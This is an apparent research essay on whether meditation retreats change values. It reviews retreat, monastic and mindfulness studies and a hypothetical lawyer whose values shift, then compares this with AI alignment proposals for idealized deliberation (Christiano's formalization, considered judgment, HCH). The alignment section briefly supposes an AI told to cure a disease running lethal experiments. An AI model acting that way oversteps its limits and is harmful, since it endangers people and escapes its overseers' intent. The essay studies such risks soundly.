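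Staloch reports that the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, but the study's abstract doesn't mention this. If participants chose their own group, the groups may have differed from the start. Staloch also points out that there was no long-term follow-up, so the study provides no evidence about lasting change, though it is good evidence about temporary states.

A noetic experience could still leave a lasting belief. Someone who has felt certain for ten minutes that all things are one may go on believing it for years, even if the feeling never returns. Wright (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that altered states can leave people less afraid of death and less interested in materialistic living. Many people would welcome both changes, though the evidence for them is usually self-reported.

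### Personality after long retreats

*Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators* compared 19 people on a silent vipassana retreat, who practised for eight or nine hours a day, with 19 matched meditators who stayed at home. The retreat group became more cooperative, less attached to having things a particular way, and happier. They also scored lower on self-directedness, which combines having goals with being able to direct one's behaviour towards them. Because the study was small and did not assign people to groups at random, any one of these results could easily be wrong.

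The fall in self-directedness is odd because long-term meditators tend to score high on it. *Mindfulness meditation and explicit and implicit indicators of personality and self-concept changes* compares 73 Buddhists who had meditated for more than two years with 28 people new to meditation. The experienced group scored higher on self-directedness, cooperativeness and self-transcendence, the tendency to see oneself as part of a larger whole. Perhaps a month of following a retreat's schedule temporarily weakens people's sense of direction, whereas ordinary practice strengthens it. Or self-directed people may be more likely to keep meditating for years.

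The longest follow-up of a retreat comes from the Shamatha Project. Researchers assessed 67 people on 16 measures of psychological functioning before and after a three-month retreat, and followed up with 46 of them seven years later. Most scores improved during the retreat and then drifted back towards their starting levels. But participants remained more agreeable (kinder and more cooperative) than before the retreat, by about half a standard deviation, and their neuroticism (the tendency to worry and become upset) remained lower by slightly less. A rise of half a standard deviation would move someone of average agreeableness to about the 70th percentile of the original group.

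This is the best evidence that a retreat can change someone for years, and most people would welcome the change. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the retreat. The control group later went on a retreat too, so there was no untrained group to compare with after seven years. Participants also kept practising. UC Davis' *7-Year Follow-Up Shows Lasting Cognitive Gains From Meditation* reports that improvements in attention in the same project also persisted, and that all 40 people in that follow-up were still meditating, for about an hour a day on average. Over seven years, that comes to roughly 2,500 hours, several times more than anyone did in the three months.

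Personality scores also depend on how people see themselves, and committed meditators may want to see themselves as kind. One solution is to ask people who know them. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, 39 experienced meditators took either psilocybin or a placebo during a five-day retreat. Four months later, the psilocybin group reported larger improvements in their psychological and social lives, and people who knew them agreed. But everyone in the study had attended the retreat, so the comparison shows the effect of the drug, not of the retreat.

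None of these studies measured values directly, and someone can become more agreeable and still want the same things as before. Most of the meditators in the original interview study reported changed motivation or goals, but they were describing themselves. Many also taught meditation, which is evidence from how they lived, though the project had recruited through teachers, which may have inflated their number.

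The Shamatha Project does include one measure that is harder to fake, facial expression. Rosenberg, Zanesco and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to the three-month retreat or a waiting list, and recorded their faces as they watched film scenes of human suffering (*Intensive meditation training influences emotional responses to suffering*, 2015). After the retreat, participants were more likely than controls to look sad, and showed less anger, contempt and disgust. They seem to have become more willing to engage with other people's pain, at least soon after the retreat. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* reports that their training included compassion practices as well as attention practices, so a retreat focused only on the breath might have changed their expressions less.

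There is very little evidence on whether retreats lastingly change people's values, because no known study has tested what people would give up for others both before a retreat and a year or more after it. The studies that measure values best involve people who were not on retreat.

### Tibetan monastics, death and the self

Many Buddhist philosophers expect that people who stop believing in a lasting self will fear death less and care more about others. The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view without relying on Buddhism. He argued that if the person who will die in forty years isn't strictly me, I have less reason to dread that death and less reason to favour myself over anyone else.

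*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction by comparing Tibetan monks and nuns in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus in India, and Americans. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars also answered some of the questions as an ideal Buddhist would.

The monastics clearly accepted the doctrine that there is no lasting self. On a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), they rated their connection with their future selves at 6 on average, compared with 79 for Americans. Every monastic answered 0 when asked about themselves in five years. 95% said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death.

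The researchers then measured fear of self-annihilation with statements such as "Dying 1 year from now frightens me because of the destruction of personality." They also asked participants to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months, and one dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants said whether they would take the medicine if it gave the stranger one extra month, then two, and so on up to more than five years.

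| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| American Christians | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |
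| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | Not asked |

The monastics feared self-annihilation far more than any other group did, and 72% would keep the medicine even if it gave the stranger more than five years of life. But they were no more afraid than most of the other groups when all six parts of the scale were combined, including worries about one's family and about punishment in the afterlife. Nichols and colleagues are therefore a little too broad in describing the monastics as having a greater fear of death.

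Several things could explain these results. The monastics may have answered more honestly than the others, or thought that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. They may also have misread the original scale, which ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect". If they read it backwards, their true score for fear of self-annihilation would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But the lay Tibetans seem to have had no such trouble with the scale, and misreading it wouldn't explain the monastics' answers about the medicine.

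Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics had changed their beliefs but not their feelings. Remembering your first kiss makes it seem that *you* were there, whatever you think about selves, and the monastics remember their lives as vividly as anyone else. The doctrine may have removed the comforting idea that a soul survives death, which would leave them with a strong sense of self in this life but no soul to carry it into the next. However, the monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, which counts against this explanation.

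This study examined religious training, not retreats. None of the monastics were long-term meditators, and Buddhist philosophers say that argument can remove only the *belief* in a self, while removing the instinctive sense of one takes prolonged meditation. People who had spent years on retreat might have given the medicine away. The study also tested everyone just once, so it can't show that monastic training made anybody more fearful or less generous. In a companion essay, *Ego, egoism and the impact of religion on ethical experience*, Garfield (2014) says only that the effects of Buddhist culture are often significant but not always the expected ones. Even so, the monastics sincerely denied having a lasting self but did not show the generosity that the theory predicts.

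### Guilt and helping

Experiments on mindfulness and helping measure behaviour or choices more directly, but most involve a single short exercise. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2022), by Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people in total. In a typical one, participants recalled wronging somebody, then either followed a recording that focused their attention on their breath or let their minds wander. Those who focused on their breath felt less guilty and were less willing to make amends.

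This makes sense if guilt is one of the feelings that meditation calms. A man who has snapped at his sister may apologize partly because he feels bad, and after a few minutes of watching his breath he may feel well enough not to apologize. In the last experiment, people were more willing to make amends after loving-kindness meditation, in which they wish others well, than after breath meditation.

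The effect of a short exercise may also depend on how people see themselves. In *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021), Poulin, Ministero and colleagues first led some participants to think of themselves as independent individuals and others in terms of their relationships. They then gave them a brief mindfulness exercise and a chance to volunteer for a charity. Mindfulness made the independent group about a third less likely to volunteer and the other group about 40% more likely. This suggests that a little meditation makes people act more on whichever view of themselves they already have in mind, rather than giving them new values.

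Longer courses have produced more favourable results. In *Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering*, Condon, Desbordes and colleagues (2013) invited people to a laboratory after an eight-week meditation course and left them in a waiting room with one free chair. An actor on crutches came in, wincing, while the other people in the room, also actors, ignored her. Ten of the 20 meditators gave up their seat, compared with three of the 19 people on a waiting list. The participants didn't know this was the test, which makes it much better than a questionnaire. But if three of those ten meditators had stayed seated, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

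Kreplin, Farias and Brazil reviewed this kind of research in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (2018) and found that compassion increased only in studies where the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, or where the control group did nothing. A teacher who believes in the practice may inspire participants to be kind, or may show them what the researchers hope to see.

The kind of practice seems to matter more than the number of hours. In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) studied a nine-month programme. Participants practised mostly at home, with a three-day retreat at the start of each three-month module. One module trained attention, another compassion, and another the ability to take other people's points of view. Altruistic behaviour,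 which the researchers measured partly with games for real money, increased mainly after the compassion module. Most silent retreats spend far more time on attention than on compassion, so if this result carries over, a retreat could change how someone experiences herself without making her more generous.

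## When a retreat changes someone's values, is that insight or distortion?

A hypothetical lawyer, Helen, goes on a three-month silent retreat. Before it, she badly wanted to become a partner in her firm and lay awake whenever her teenage son was in trouble. She comes home calm and content. She still does her job competently but no longer cares about promotion. She is kind to her husband and son but doesn't miss them when she is away, and when her son fails his exams she feels very little. Her husband thinks something is wrong with her. Helen says she used to be caught up in a story about herself and now sees clearly.

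There is little direct evidence on how often retreats change people's values, but suppose Helen's change is real and lasting. She and her husband could try to settle their disagreement by asking whether she approves of the change now, whether she would have approved of it beforehand, how well she functions, and whether the retreat would have made her just as sure of something else.

### Approval afterwards and beforehand

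Helen is glad she went, and people often use expected gladness as a guide. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a writer who skips a movie to work on a paper because she knows she will be glad tomorrow. Harman also imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices but leave her happy with them and glad she had taken it, and that gladness is no reason to take the drug.

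Harman states a principle that might separate the two cases. If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable, she should prefer it now. This doesn't help Helen and her husband, because they disagree about whether the last condition is met, and he thinks the retreat has made her a worse judge of what matters.

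Harman doubts the reasoning even when the later gladness is reasonable. Someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority might join the army reserves, become tough and respectful, and come to value those traits. She would be glad she joined, but Harman argues that this doesn't show she should have. Sometimes a person would be glad whichever option she chose. If Helen had stayed at home and become a partner, she would probably have been glad of that too, and both predictions can't show what she ought to have done.

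Checking whether people still approve of a change once they are home rules out some changes. One retreatant, for example, abandoned an insight about a job as soon as the retreat ended. But the check is unreliable when a change also alters the standard by which the person judges it, as Helen's may have done.

Her approval beforehand would at least be independent of the retreat. If someone had asked Helen before the retreat whether she wanted to feel very little when her son failed his exams, she would have said no. But if they had asked whether she wanted to be less attached to success and failure, she might well have said yes, even though both questions describe the same change.

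She also couldn't have known what the change would feel like. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on what mothers say. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and may take this as evidence about the choice to have them. Retreat veterans may be unreliable for a similar reason, since the retreat may have shaped the values on which they base their recommendation.

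A further difficulty is that the earlier self may be the one who is wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, containing no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and a more compelling vision of life afterwards. But a man who despises his neighbours might equally refuse to read a book that would make him like them. If prior approval always determined whether a change in values was insight, nobody could learn that their present values were mistaken.

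### Functioning and the source of the conviction

*Progress or Pathology* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) quotes a meditation teacher whose definition of mental illness is "largely functional". By that standard Helen is well, because she works, looks after herself and gets on with her family. But someone looking only at behaviour would also have found nothing wrong with the mother who put her children to bed every night for a year and felt nothing for them.

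People can also function badly because they have understood something. An arms dealer who grasps what his weapons do may be unable to go to work. Helen's functioning shows that she can still do what her old life required, but not whether she is right to care about it less.

The fourth test concerns how she became convinced. Carlsmith suggests that a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could convince you of anything. Helen spent three months in silence, listening to talks by teachers she admired. If talks praising family duty would have sent her home equally sure that nothing mattered except her son, her certainty is poor evidence about careers or families.

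Convictions formed on retreats deserve some suspicion because similar conditions can evidently produce strong conviction about very different things, at least in meditators who run into difficulties. The delusion-like ideas that Solomonova and colleagues collected ranged from a mission to save the world to a teacher's approaching death. Ideas that seemed to give a person special knowledge were particularly likely to keep a religious or paranormal meaning for that person.

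Attachments that most people would never give up also fail the test. As Carlsmith points out, we would have loved a different home town or family if we had grown up in it. Helen would have been devoted to whichever child she had, so her old devotion to her son does no better on this test than her new detachment. An idea can also pass the test and still be harmful, because some ideas may overpower people through their content.

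### How teachers and clinicians tell progress from illness

Meditation teachers have to make such judgments with a distressed student in front of them. Lindahl and colleagues went back to the project's original interviews to find out how teachers made them. The interviewers had no standard question on the subject, but all but three people discussed it. Some of the teachers were also clinicians, so the study does not compare two separate professions.

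The researchers sorted people's reasons into eleven criteria. Ten had appeared in earlier research on distinguishing religious experience from mental illness. The eleventh was new: whether the teacher had the skill, time and staff to cope. Almost every criterion had exceptions.

| Criterion | Usual sign of a problem | Exception or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Feeling overwhelmed for days | Terror can be an expected stage of insight practice |
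| Control | Being unable to contain the experience | In one stage, according to a teacher, the practice "takes over" |
| Duration | Fear that continues after the person stops meditating | A lasting change in the sense of self can be a goal |
| Functioning | Being unable to communicate | Ordinary functioning can return slowly after a retreat without any illness |
| Critical attitude | Taking visions for reality | A belief can be odd without being psychotic |
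| Health history | Earlier mental illness | People with no history of mania have become manic on courses |

Teachers consistently treated suicidal thoughts as an emergency, and they commonly stepped in when a student became elated and stopped sleeping or eating. Responses to other experiences could differ sharply. A Theravāda teacher called any vision or hallucination a "big red flag", but a Zen teacher told a student that hers was encouraging, though she should let it go. When one meditator fell into a trance and yelled, members of her community sat with her until she was calmer. The Zen monastery sent away the student who roared at a nun.

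Sometimes people disagreed about the same meditator. One teacher thought a student was psychotic, while the nun who had referred the student blamed "spirit harm". Another meditator decided, with other people's encouragement, that her strange bodily sensations were a release of *kuṇḍalinī*, a spiritual energy in Indian traditions. When she told her retreat centre, the staff said they didn't believe in such releases. A third had been in psychiatric care twice before a neurologist gave her a more spiritual explanation, that she went into deep meditative states very quickly and had trouble coming out.

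Clinical training did seem to make teachers more inclined to watch for signs of an overwrought nervous system. One teacher who was also a clinician took restlessness, altered breathing and difficulty with eye contact as evidence that an experience wasn't part of meditation. Another teacher in the study regarded nearly everything that comes up on retreat as part of the retreat, believing that the practice purifies the mind. These two could reach opposite conclusions about the same student. Another clinician who taught meditation objected that psychosis isn't spiritual just because a retreat triggered it.

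Lindahl and colleagues especially criticise judging an experience by its eventual benefits. One teacher distinguished depression from a "dark night", a difficult phase of spiritual practice, by whether it ended in equanimity. This test is useless while the person is still suffering. It also allows teachers to credit the practice when things turn out well and to blame the student's psychiatric history when they don't. Helen's contentment would count in the retreat's favour on this criterion, which repeats the test of later approval.

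She would pass most of the other criteria too. She isn't distressed or out of control, and she has no visions. But the criteria were mainly used to decide who needed help, which the researchers think is often more important than classifying the experience. Helen may not need help and still be mistaken about how much her son should matter to her.

Lindahl and colleagues recommend taking seriously the criteria the meditator herself would want to use. They admit that this can fail in mania or delusion, when she may be unable to judge her own interests, and they suggest also considering her relationships inside and outside the meditation community. That would give Helen's husband a say. His view is valuable because he knew her before she changed, but he also wants her to be the way she was.

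### If the ordinary self is an illusion

Helen's claim to see clearly might be true. Many Buddhist philosophers hold that a person is a stream of sensations, feelings and thoughts, with no self that owns them. In the eighteenth century, David Hume reported that when he looked inward he found only particular perceptions. If they are right, the ordinary sense of being a single, lasting owner of one's experiences is a mistake, and some of what looks like damage on retreats is accurate perception.

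Theravāda teachers describe a stage of insight practice in which everything seems to dissolve, followed by a stage of fear. A teacher in Lindahl and colleagues' study distinguished this fear from everyday worry, saying it comes from realizing that you have been perceiving the world incorrectly and that nothing in it is substantial. If the teacher is right, the meditator is like a man who can't sleep because he has found out that his savings are gone. A questionnaire about distress and functioning would record harm in both cases, even though the distress comes from a true belief.

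The Buddhist view may be wrong. Failing to find a self by looking inward doesn't prove that there isn't one. Or the self may be real in the way a nation is, made up entirely of other things but not an illusion. The experience of having no self is also weaker evidence for the view than it seems, because people with depersonalization can have something like it without ever meditating. Long practice might produce the feeling whether or not the view is true.

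If the doctrine is true, though, it could explain why Helen cares less about promotion, since there is no self for a promotion to glorify, but not why she should care less about her son's unhappiness, which hurts just as much if no self owns it. The Indian Buddhist Śāntideva argued that suffering should be prevented whoever it seems to belong to, so the doctrine should lead Helen to care more about strangers without caring any less about her son.

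Her husband can check whether Helen is now as moved by a stranger's troubles as by her son's. If she is, the doctrine may account for the change. If she is less moved by everyone's troubles, emotional numbing is a better explanation. But accepting the doctrine doesn't necessarily make people kinder. The Tibetan monastics who sincerely denied having a lasting self were less willing than others to give up the medicine.

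### When there is no independent standard

Whether selves exist is a question of fact, but it is much less clear that there is a fact about how much Helen should care about her career. Many people who doubt that there is one adopt what Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value, for example one who was better informed and had thought for longer. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept this view, but argues that it can't supply the authority people want from it.

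He starts with a robot whose only goal, making paperclips, is written into its code. An engineer could make this robot cleverer and check that the goal had stayed the same. Humans instead have a tangle of desires, habits and opinions, which idealization is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. We therefore can't require the process to preserve a person's true values or to reach the right answer, because her true values are whatever it produces and no right answer exists apart from it.

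Insight is very hard to separate from what Carlsmith calls "mind-hacking". He imagines machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive a strong reward, much as they do from travel or love. They may have become addicted or discovered how good the experience is. One of these descriptions could be correct if there is a truth about value, but otherwise it is hard to see what would make it correct. The same goes for a meditator who finds a peace on retreat that makes everything else seem trivial.

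Asking whether someone would endorse a change with full information would correct mistakes about means, but it may not settle whether a change in values is insight. In Carlsmith's example of a mistake about means, Alfred takes his dog to the park to make it happy, unaware that it is a robot with no feelings. Helen, however, may have no false beliefs about her firm or her son. She knows what happened in his exams and roughly how he feels, but she can't work out from these facts how much weight to give them.

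Full information may not even lead to a single result, because the order of a person's experiences could determine which values she ends up with. Suppose Helen's father dies the year before her retreat. Grief might convince her that family matters most, and she might spend the retreat resolving to be closer to her son. If he dies the year after, she might meet his death calmly and take her calm as proof that what she learned on the retreat was right. She has the same two experiences either way but ends up with different values, and neither order is more natural than the other.

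Carlsmith concedes that the different people someone might become could still agree about a lot. Hardly any of them, for example, would want to devote their lives to eating bricks. But they might differ on the relative importance of work, family and peace of mind.

Someone who believes in objective values can escape the theoretical problem by saying that the retreat was a distortion if it led Helen away from the truth. But they would still have to rely on the same imperfect tests to find out whether it did. Carlsmith's answer is that people must choose in the end. A friend told him he was worried that the friend's idealized self might turn out to be a villain, and Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject that self's values. This answer is useful to someone who is still deciding whether to go on a retreat. It helps Helen less, because she would be choosing after the retreat had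 already changed her.

### Small steps and drift

If no one can certify a process of change from outside, a person might still have some trust in the result if she changes gradually. She starts with an improvement she has good reason to want, such as more sleep or more time to think, and each improved version of her then chooses the next step. Carlsmith considers it reasonable to defer to this kind of idealization. It works best at the start, when there are obvious faults to correct. Later steps raise the same hard questions about what counts as an improvement.

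Helen could have gone away for a week, spent a month at home with her family, and then decided whether to go for longer. Instead she made one large decision, and for the next three months leaving would have meant breaking a commitment. Her teachers may also have seen any doubts as part of the process. An outcome like hers is therefore weak evidence against a method that gives people real chances to stop.

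But each step also changes the person who approves the next one. Suppose Helen accepts any step that reduces her current concern for her son by no more than 5%, because such a small loss seems worth the extra calm. After 14 steps of 5% each, she would have less than half her original concern (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and after 20 steps about 36%. She would have approved every step, even though the total loss would have horrified her at the start.

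Helen could guard against this by comparing herself with her starting point each time, perhaps using a letter she wrote before she began. But if she rejects every change that conflicts with the letter, her old values decide everything, and they may have been wrong. Most adults have values that would have bored or shocked them at ten, and few regret it. So a long drift isn't necessarily bad, and Helen can't tell whether hers was just because she approved of each step. Someone who hasn't taken those steps with her, such as her husband, is better placed to notice how far she has gone. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, a crowd of copies has this role, watching over the one who explores.

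## What do proposals for idealized deliberation ask of the reasoner?

Helen only has to decide what to do with her own life. People who design AI systems face her problem on a larger scale, because a very capable system needs a goal, and nobody can write down everything that matters to people. An incomplete instruction can go badly wrong. For example, a system told only to cure a disease might run lethal experiments. The designers could ask people to approve each plan, but people can judge only plans they understand, and may judge even those hastily.

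Some alignment researchers therefore describe human values indirectly, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of pointing an AI to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world *w*, written *U*(*w*), as how good I would judge *w* to be after ideal reflection, and has the AI choose the action with the highest expected *U*.

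Idealized deliberation spares the designers from listing their values, but somebody still has to reflect, if only hypothetically. Carlsmith's argument that there may be no independent standard for checking the result applies to every version of the proposal, but the versions differ greatly in what the person reflecting would experience.

### One simulated person with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

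The definition begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. It places this simulated person in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power. The AI adopts whatever values the person eventually decides on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the person as spending centuries reflecting on the nature of the good.

The AI would reason about what the person would conclude without anyone having to run the simulation, much as a mathematician can define the number of primes below 2^(2^100) and estimate it without listing them. But if a real person would break down in that environment, an accurate prediction would include the breakdown, and the AI would then aim for whatever the person decided afterwards.

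*Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's short summary of the proposal, gives the practical reason that people who feel threatened by catastrophe should work on staying alive and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with more time. One critic compared this to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon to work on the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since no one has to build this city, but the AI would still need to predict its inhabitants well.

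The simulated person starts alone, and can have company only by using the computer to simulate other people or more copies of himself. Nobody outside can help him, so if he accidentally started a program that never finished, the whole process could hang without giving an answer. Christiano suggested a safeguard that would stop such programs, but he also wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length, which no fixed time limit allows.

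### A few days with an oracle

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano asks much less of the reasoner. A person has a few days to answer a question. He can write programs, run experiments and talk to a friend. He also has an oracle that immediately answers any other question with his own considered judgment, which is whatever he would have written after spending the same few days on that question, with the same oracle.

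The oracle *J* reflects the person's considered judgment if *J*(*Q*) = *R*[*Q*, *J*] for every question *Q*, where *R*[*Q*, *J*] is the answer he writes to *Q* when he can consult *J*. More thinking would then change none of his answers. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists, provided it can give randomized answers.

The definition is circular, but chess shows how it can still produce good answers. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position. The person lists White's legal moves and asks the oracle about the position after each one. If White wins in any of them, he answers yes. The oracle's answers come from the same procedure applied one move later, and so on until checkmate, where he can see the result for himself. He never looks more than one move ahead, yet his answers are perfect. (He does have to watch for games that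 go round in circles.)

Each question starts from the same moment in the person's life, so the process is, in Christiano's words, "the same two days unfolding over and over again". The person might in effect consider a trillion questions, but he never gets older or remembers the other questions. He has his ordinary surroundings, including his friends.

The proposal requires a reasoner with enough ability and time. A four-year-old with such an oracle would still have silly opinions about economics, and an adult with only a few seconds per question might do no better. Christiano hopes that adults with a few days are past some threshold, because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to use the answer. He gives reasons for this hope but no proof, and the person would need longer if the threshold were a few months of thought.

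### How HCH answers a question

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", has a similar structure. In the post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

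Suppose a town council asks Hugh whether opening its library on Sundays would cost more than £20,000 a year, and gives him the accounts.

1. Hugh asks the machine two sub-questions: what would the staff cost, and what would heating and lighting cost? He attaches the relevant pages to each.
2. One copy of Hugh receives the staff question. He asks how many hours of work a Sunday would need and what an hour costs.
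3. Two more copies look up the answers, 12 hours and £25, without asking anything further.
4. The copy with the staff question works out 12 × £25 × 52 = £15,600 a year.
5. Another copy finds that heating and lighting would cost £60 a Sunday, or £3,120 a year.
6. Hugh adds the two figures, gets £18,720 and answers no.

Four of the five Hughs saw only a fragment of the problem, and none had any reason to examine his feelings. If the council had asked whether Sunday opening was *worth* £18,720, Hugh could have delegated questions about how many people would come and what else the money could buy. But one of the copies would eventually have had to ask himself how much he cares about a quiet place to read compared with a mended road.

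The tree works only if each copy of Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller questions. Commenting on Christiano's post, Vaniver pointed out that if Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies, none of whom does any work.

Another commenter, Rafael Harth, noted that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think, not counting time spent waiting for answers. Harth added that nobody knows whether any human would produce superhuman answers with an hour per copy. That depends on whether hard problems can be broken into pieces small enough for one person to handle in an hour.

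### A billion days of thought

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano what HCH could do with limited resources: ten levels, ten sub-questions per person and one day of thinking each. The first level has one person, the second has ten, and the tenth has a billion. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 9 = 1,111,111,111 people.

The people in the tree do about three million years of thinking in total, but each of them thinks for only a day. Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level and have no one to consult. If everybody asked all ten sub-questions at once, the whole tree could finish in about ten days.

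The total thinking time grows in proportion to *t*. If each copy had an hour, the same tree would do about 127,000 years of thinking. Ten days each, the length of a Goenka course, would give 30 million years, and three months each would give 278 million. A designer who wants more thinking can therefore add levels to the tree without giving any copy more time, or keep the same tree and give each copy as much time as a retreat lasts.

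Christiano guessed that the one-day tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity if copies could also pass one another pointers (references to material too long to copy out). He said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. This objection is serious because fluency comes from practice, and one copy can't pass it to another in a note. Some understanding of one's own values may be like this too. If Goldstein is right that meditation deepens in the third month of a retreat, ninety people who each meditated for one day would not reach that depth.

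Some alignment researchers treat HCH as a stand-in for one person thinking for a very long time. This is reasonable for tasks such as choosing where to buy a house. A person with unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood in every city and compare safety, prices and things to do. Hugh, the human in HCH, could instead send a copy of himself to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have other copies combine the reports, and get much the same result. Others have objected that HCH is more like an enormous bureaucracy, and that it matches one person's long thinking only when a problem divides neatly.

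A tree with eight levels, in which each person thinks for a day, would do about 30,000 years of thinking in total, more than one person thinking for 10,000 years. But that one person would live through all 10,000 years, about 80 times the longest recorded human life. By the end, he might remember little of the life he had when he started.

| Design | Longest that one person thinks | Company | What he remembers | Questions |
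|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 formalization | Centuries or more | None, until he simulates some | His whole stay, as far as he can | What is good |
| Considered judgment | A few days | Friends, as in ordinary life | His life before, plus this question | Any |
| HCH with a day each | A day | Copies, through questions and answers | His life before, plus this question | Any, mostly narrow |
| One person for 10,000 years | 10,000 years | Not specified | As much as a brain can hold | Not specified |

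The 2012 formalization most resembles a retreat, though it is far more extreme. The person deliberates alone, with no fixed end, on a subject that requires him to examine his own values. HCH, if each copy has a day, resembles a retreat much less, and most of the copies would do something closer to office work.

### Would the reasoner stay sane?

People who discussed these proposals noticed that the reasoner might not cope. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined that someone had kidnapped you, shut you in a box and told you to spend the rest of your life answering an obvious moral question. You might become resentful, develop "some sort of mental illness after the first 10 years", or give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment, an obvious remedy, might distract you or change your values, and if the simulation was going to end when you answered, you might think mainly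 about your death.

Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would quickly make himself a very pleasant environment and create a community to work alongside. He accepted that the person's values could change in other ways. For instance, someone who realized he existed only hypothetically might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

The pleasant environment deals with boredom and loneliness, but the person has to build it first. Another commenter argued that this was far too hard for one person, who would have to recreate other people, organize them, and keep both their values and his own from drifting. He might also give in to the temptations of unlimited power, for example by simulating an attractive companion and then putting off the question forever. A retreat centre, by contrast, provides a timetable and teachers, and sends everybody home on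 a fixed date.

In a later discussion, a critic of indirect normativity warned that people might get "very twisted" in an ideal environment, in ways nobody can yet predict, or that social pressures among them might become harmful. A defender answered that the people inside could anticipate this, isolate part of the process and examine it from outside, as a crowd of copies watches the explorer in Carlsmith's thought experiment. The critic doubted that they would foresee every danger in time, since they might already have altered themselves. Including many different people would help them spot dangers, but it would also make trouble within the group more likely.

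Christiano made the most direct remark about duration. He said that if all goes well, HCH can be thought of as a human thinking for a long time. People tend to presume that such a human would stay aligned, he said, but HCH doesn't automatically ensure this, and neither would letting a human live for 10,000 years.

A rough calculation supports him by showing how a risk small enough to ignore in a normal life can become nearly certain in a much longer one. In the general population, the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders is 26.6 per 100,000 people. If that rate stayed constant, someone who lived for 10,000 years would have a 93% chance of at least one episode (1 − 0.999734¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93), even in ordinary surroundings. The real risk varies with age and between people, and a simulation might leave out some of the biological causes.

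A later version of indirect normativity relies on people much more like those alive now. They would live in the real world under their AI's protection and gradually pass decisions on to their future selves. The change came partly from a worry that hypothetical humans in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

Short episodes may protect Hugh from the strain of a long stay, but a harmful idea could still spread between copies through their answers. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes the worst case, an answer *V* that leads anyone who reads it to answer his own question with *V*. If the oracle gave *V* to every question, the person would always write *V*, and the equation *J*(*Q*) = *R*[*Q*, *J*] would hold. Christiano thought this extreme outcome unlikely, partly because the person can answer some questions without help. cousin_it raised the same worry about HCH,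 and Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution if chains of questions can go on forever, and that someone then has to rule out the bad ones. The ten-level tree avoids this problem because every chain ends with a person who answers alone, though that person could still write something that misleads everyone above him.

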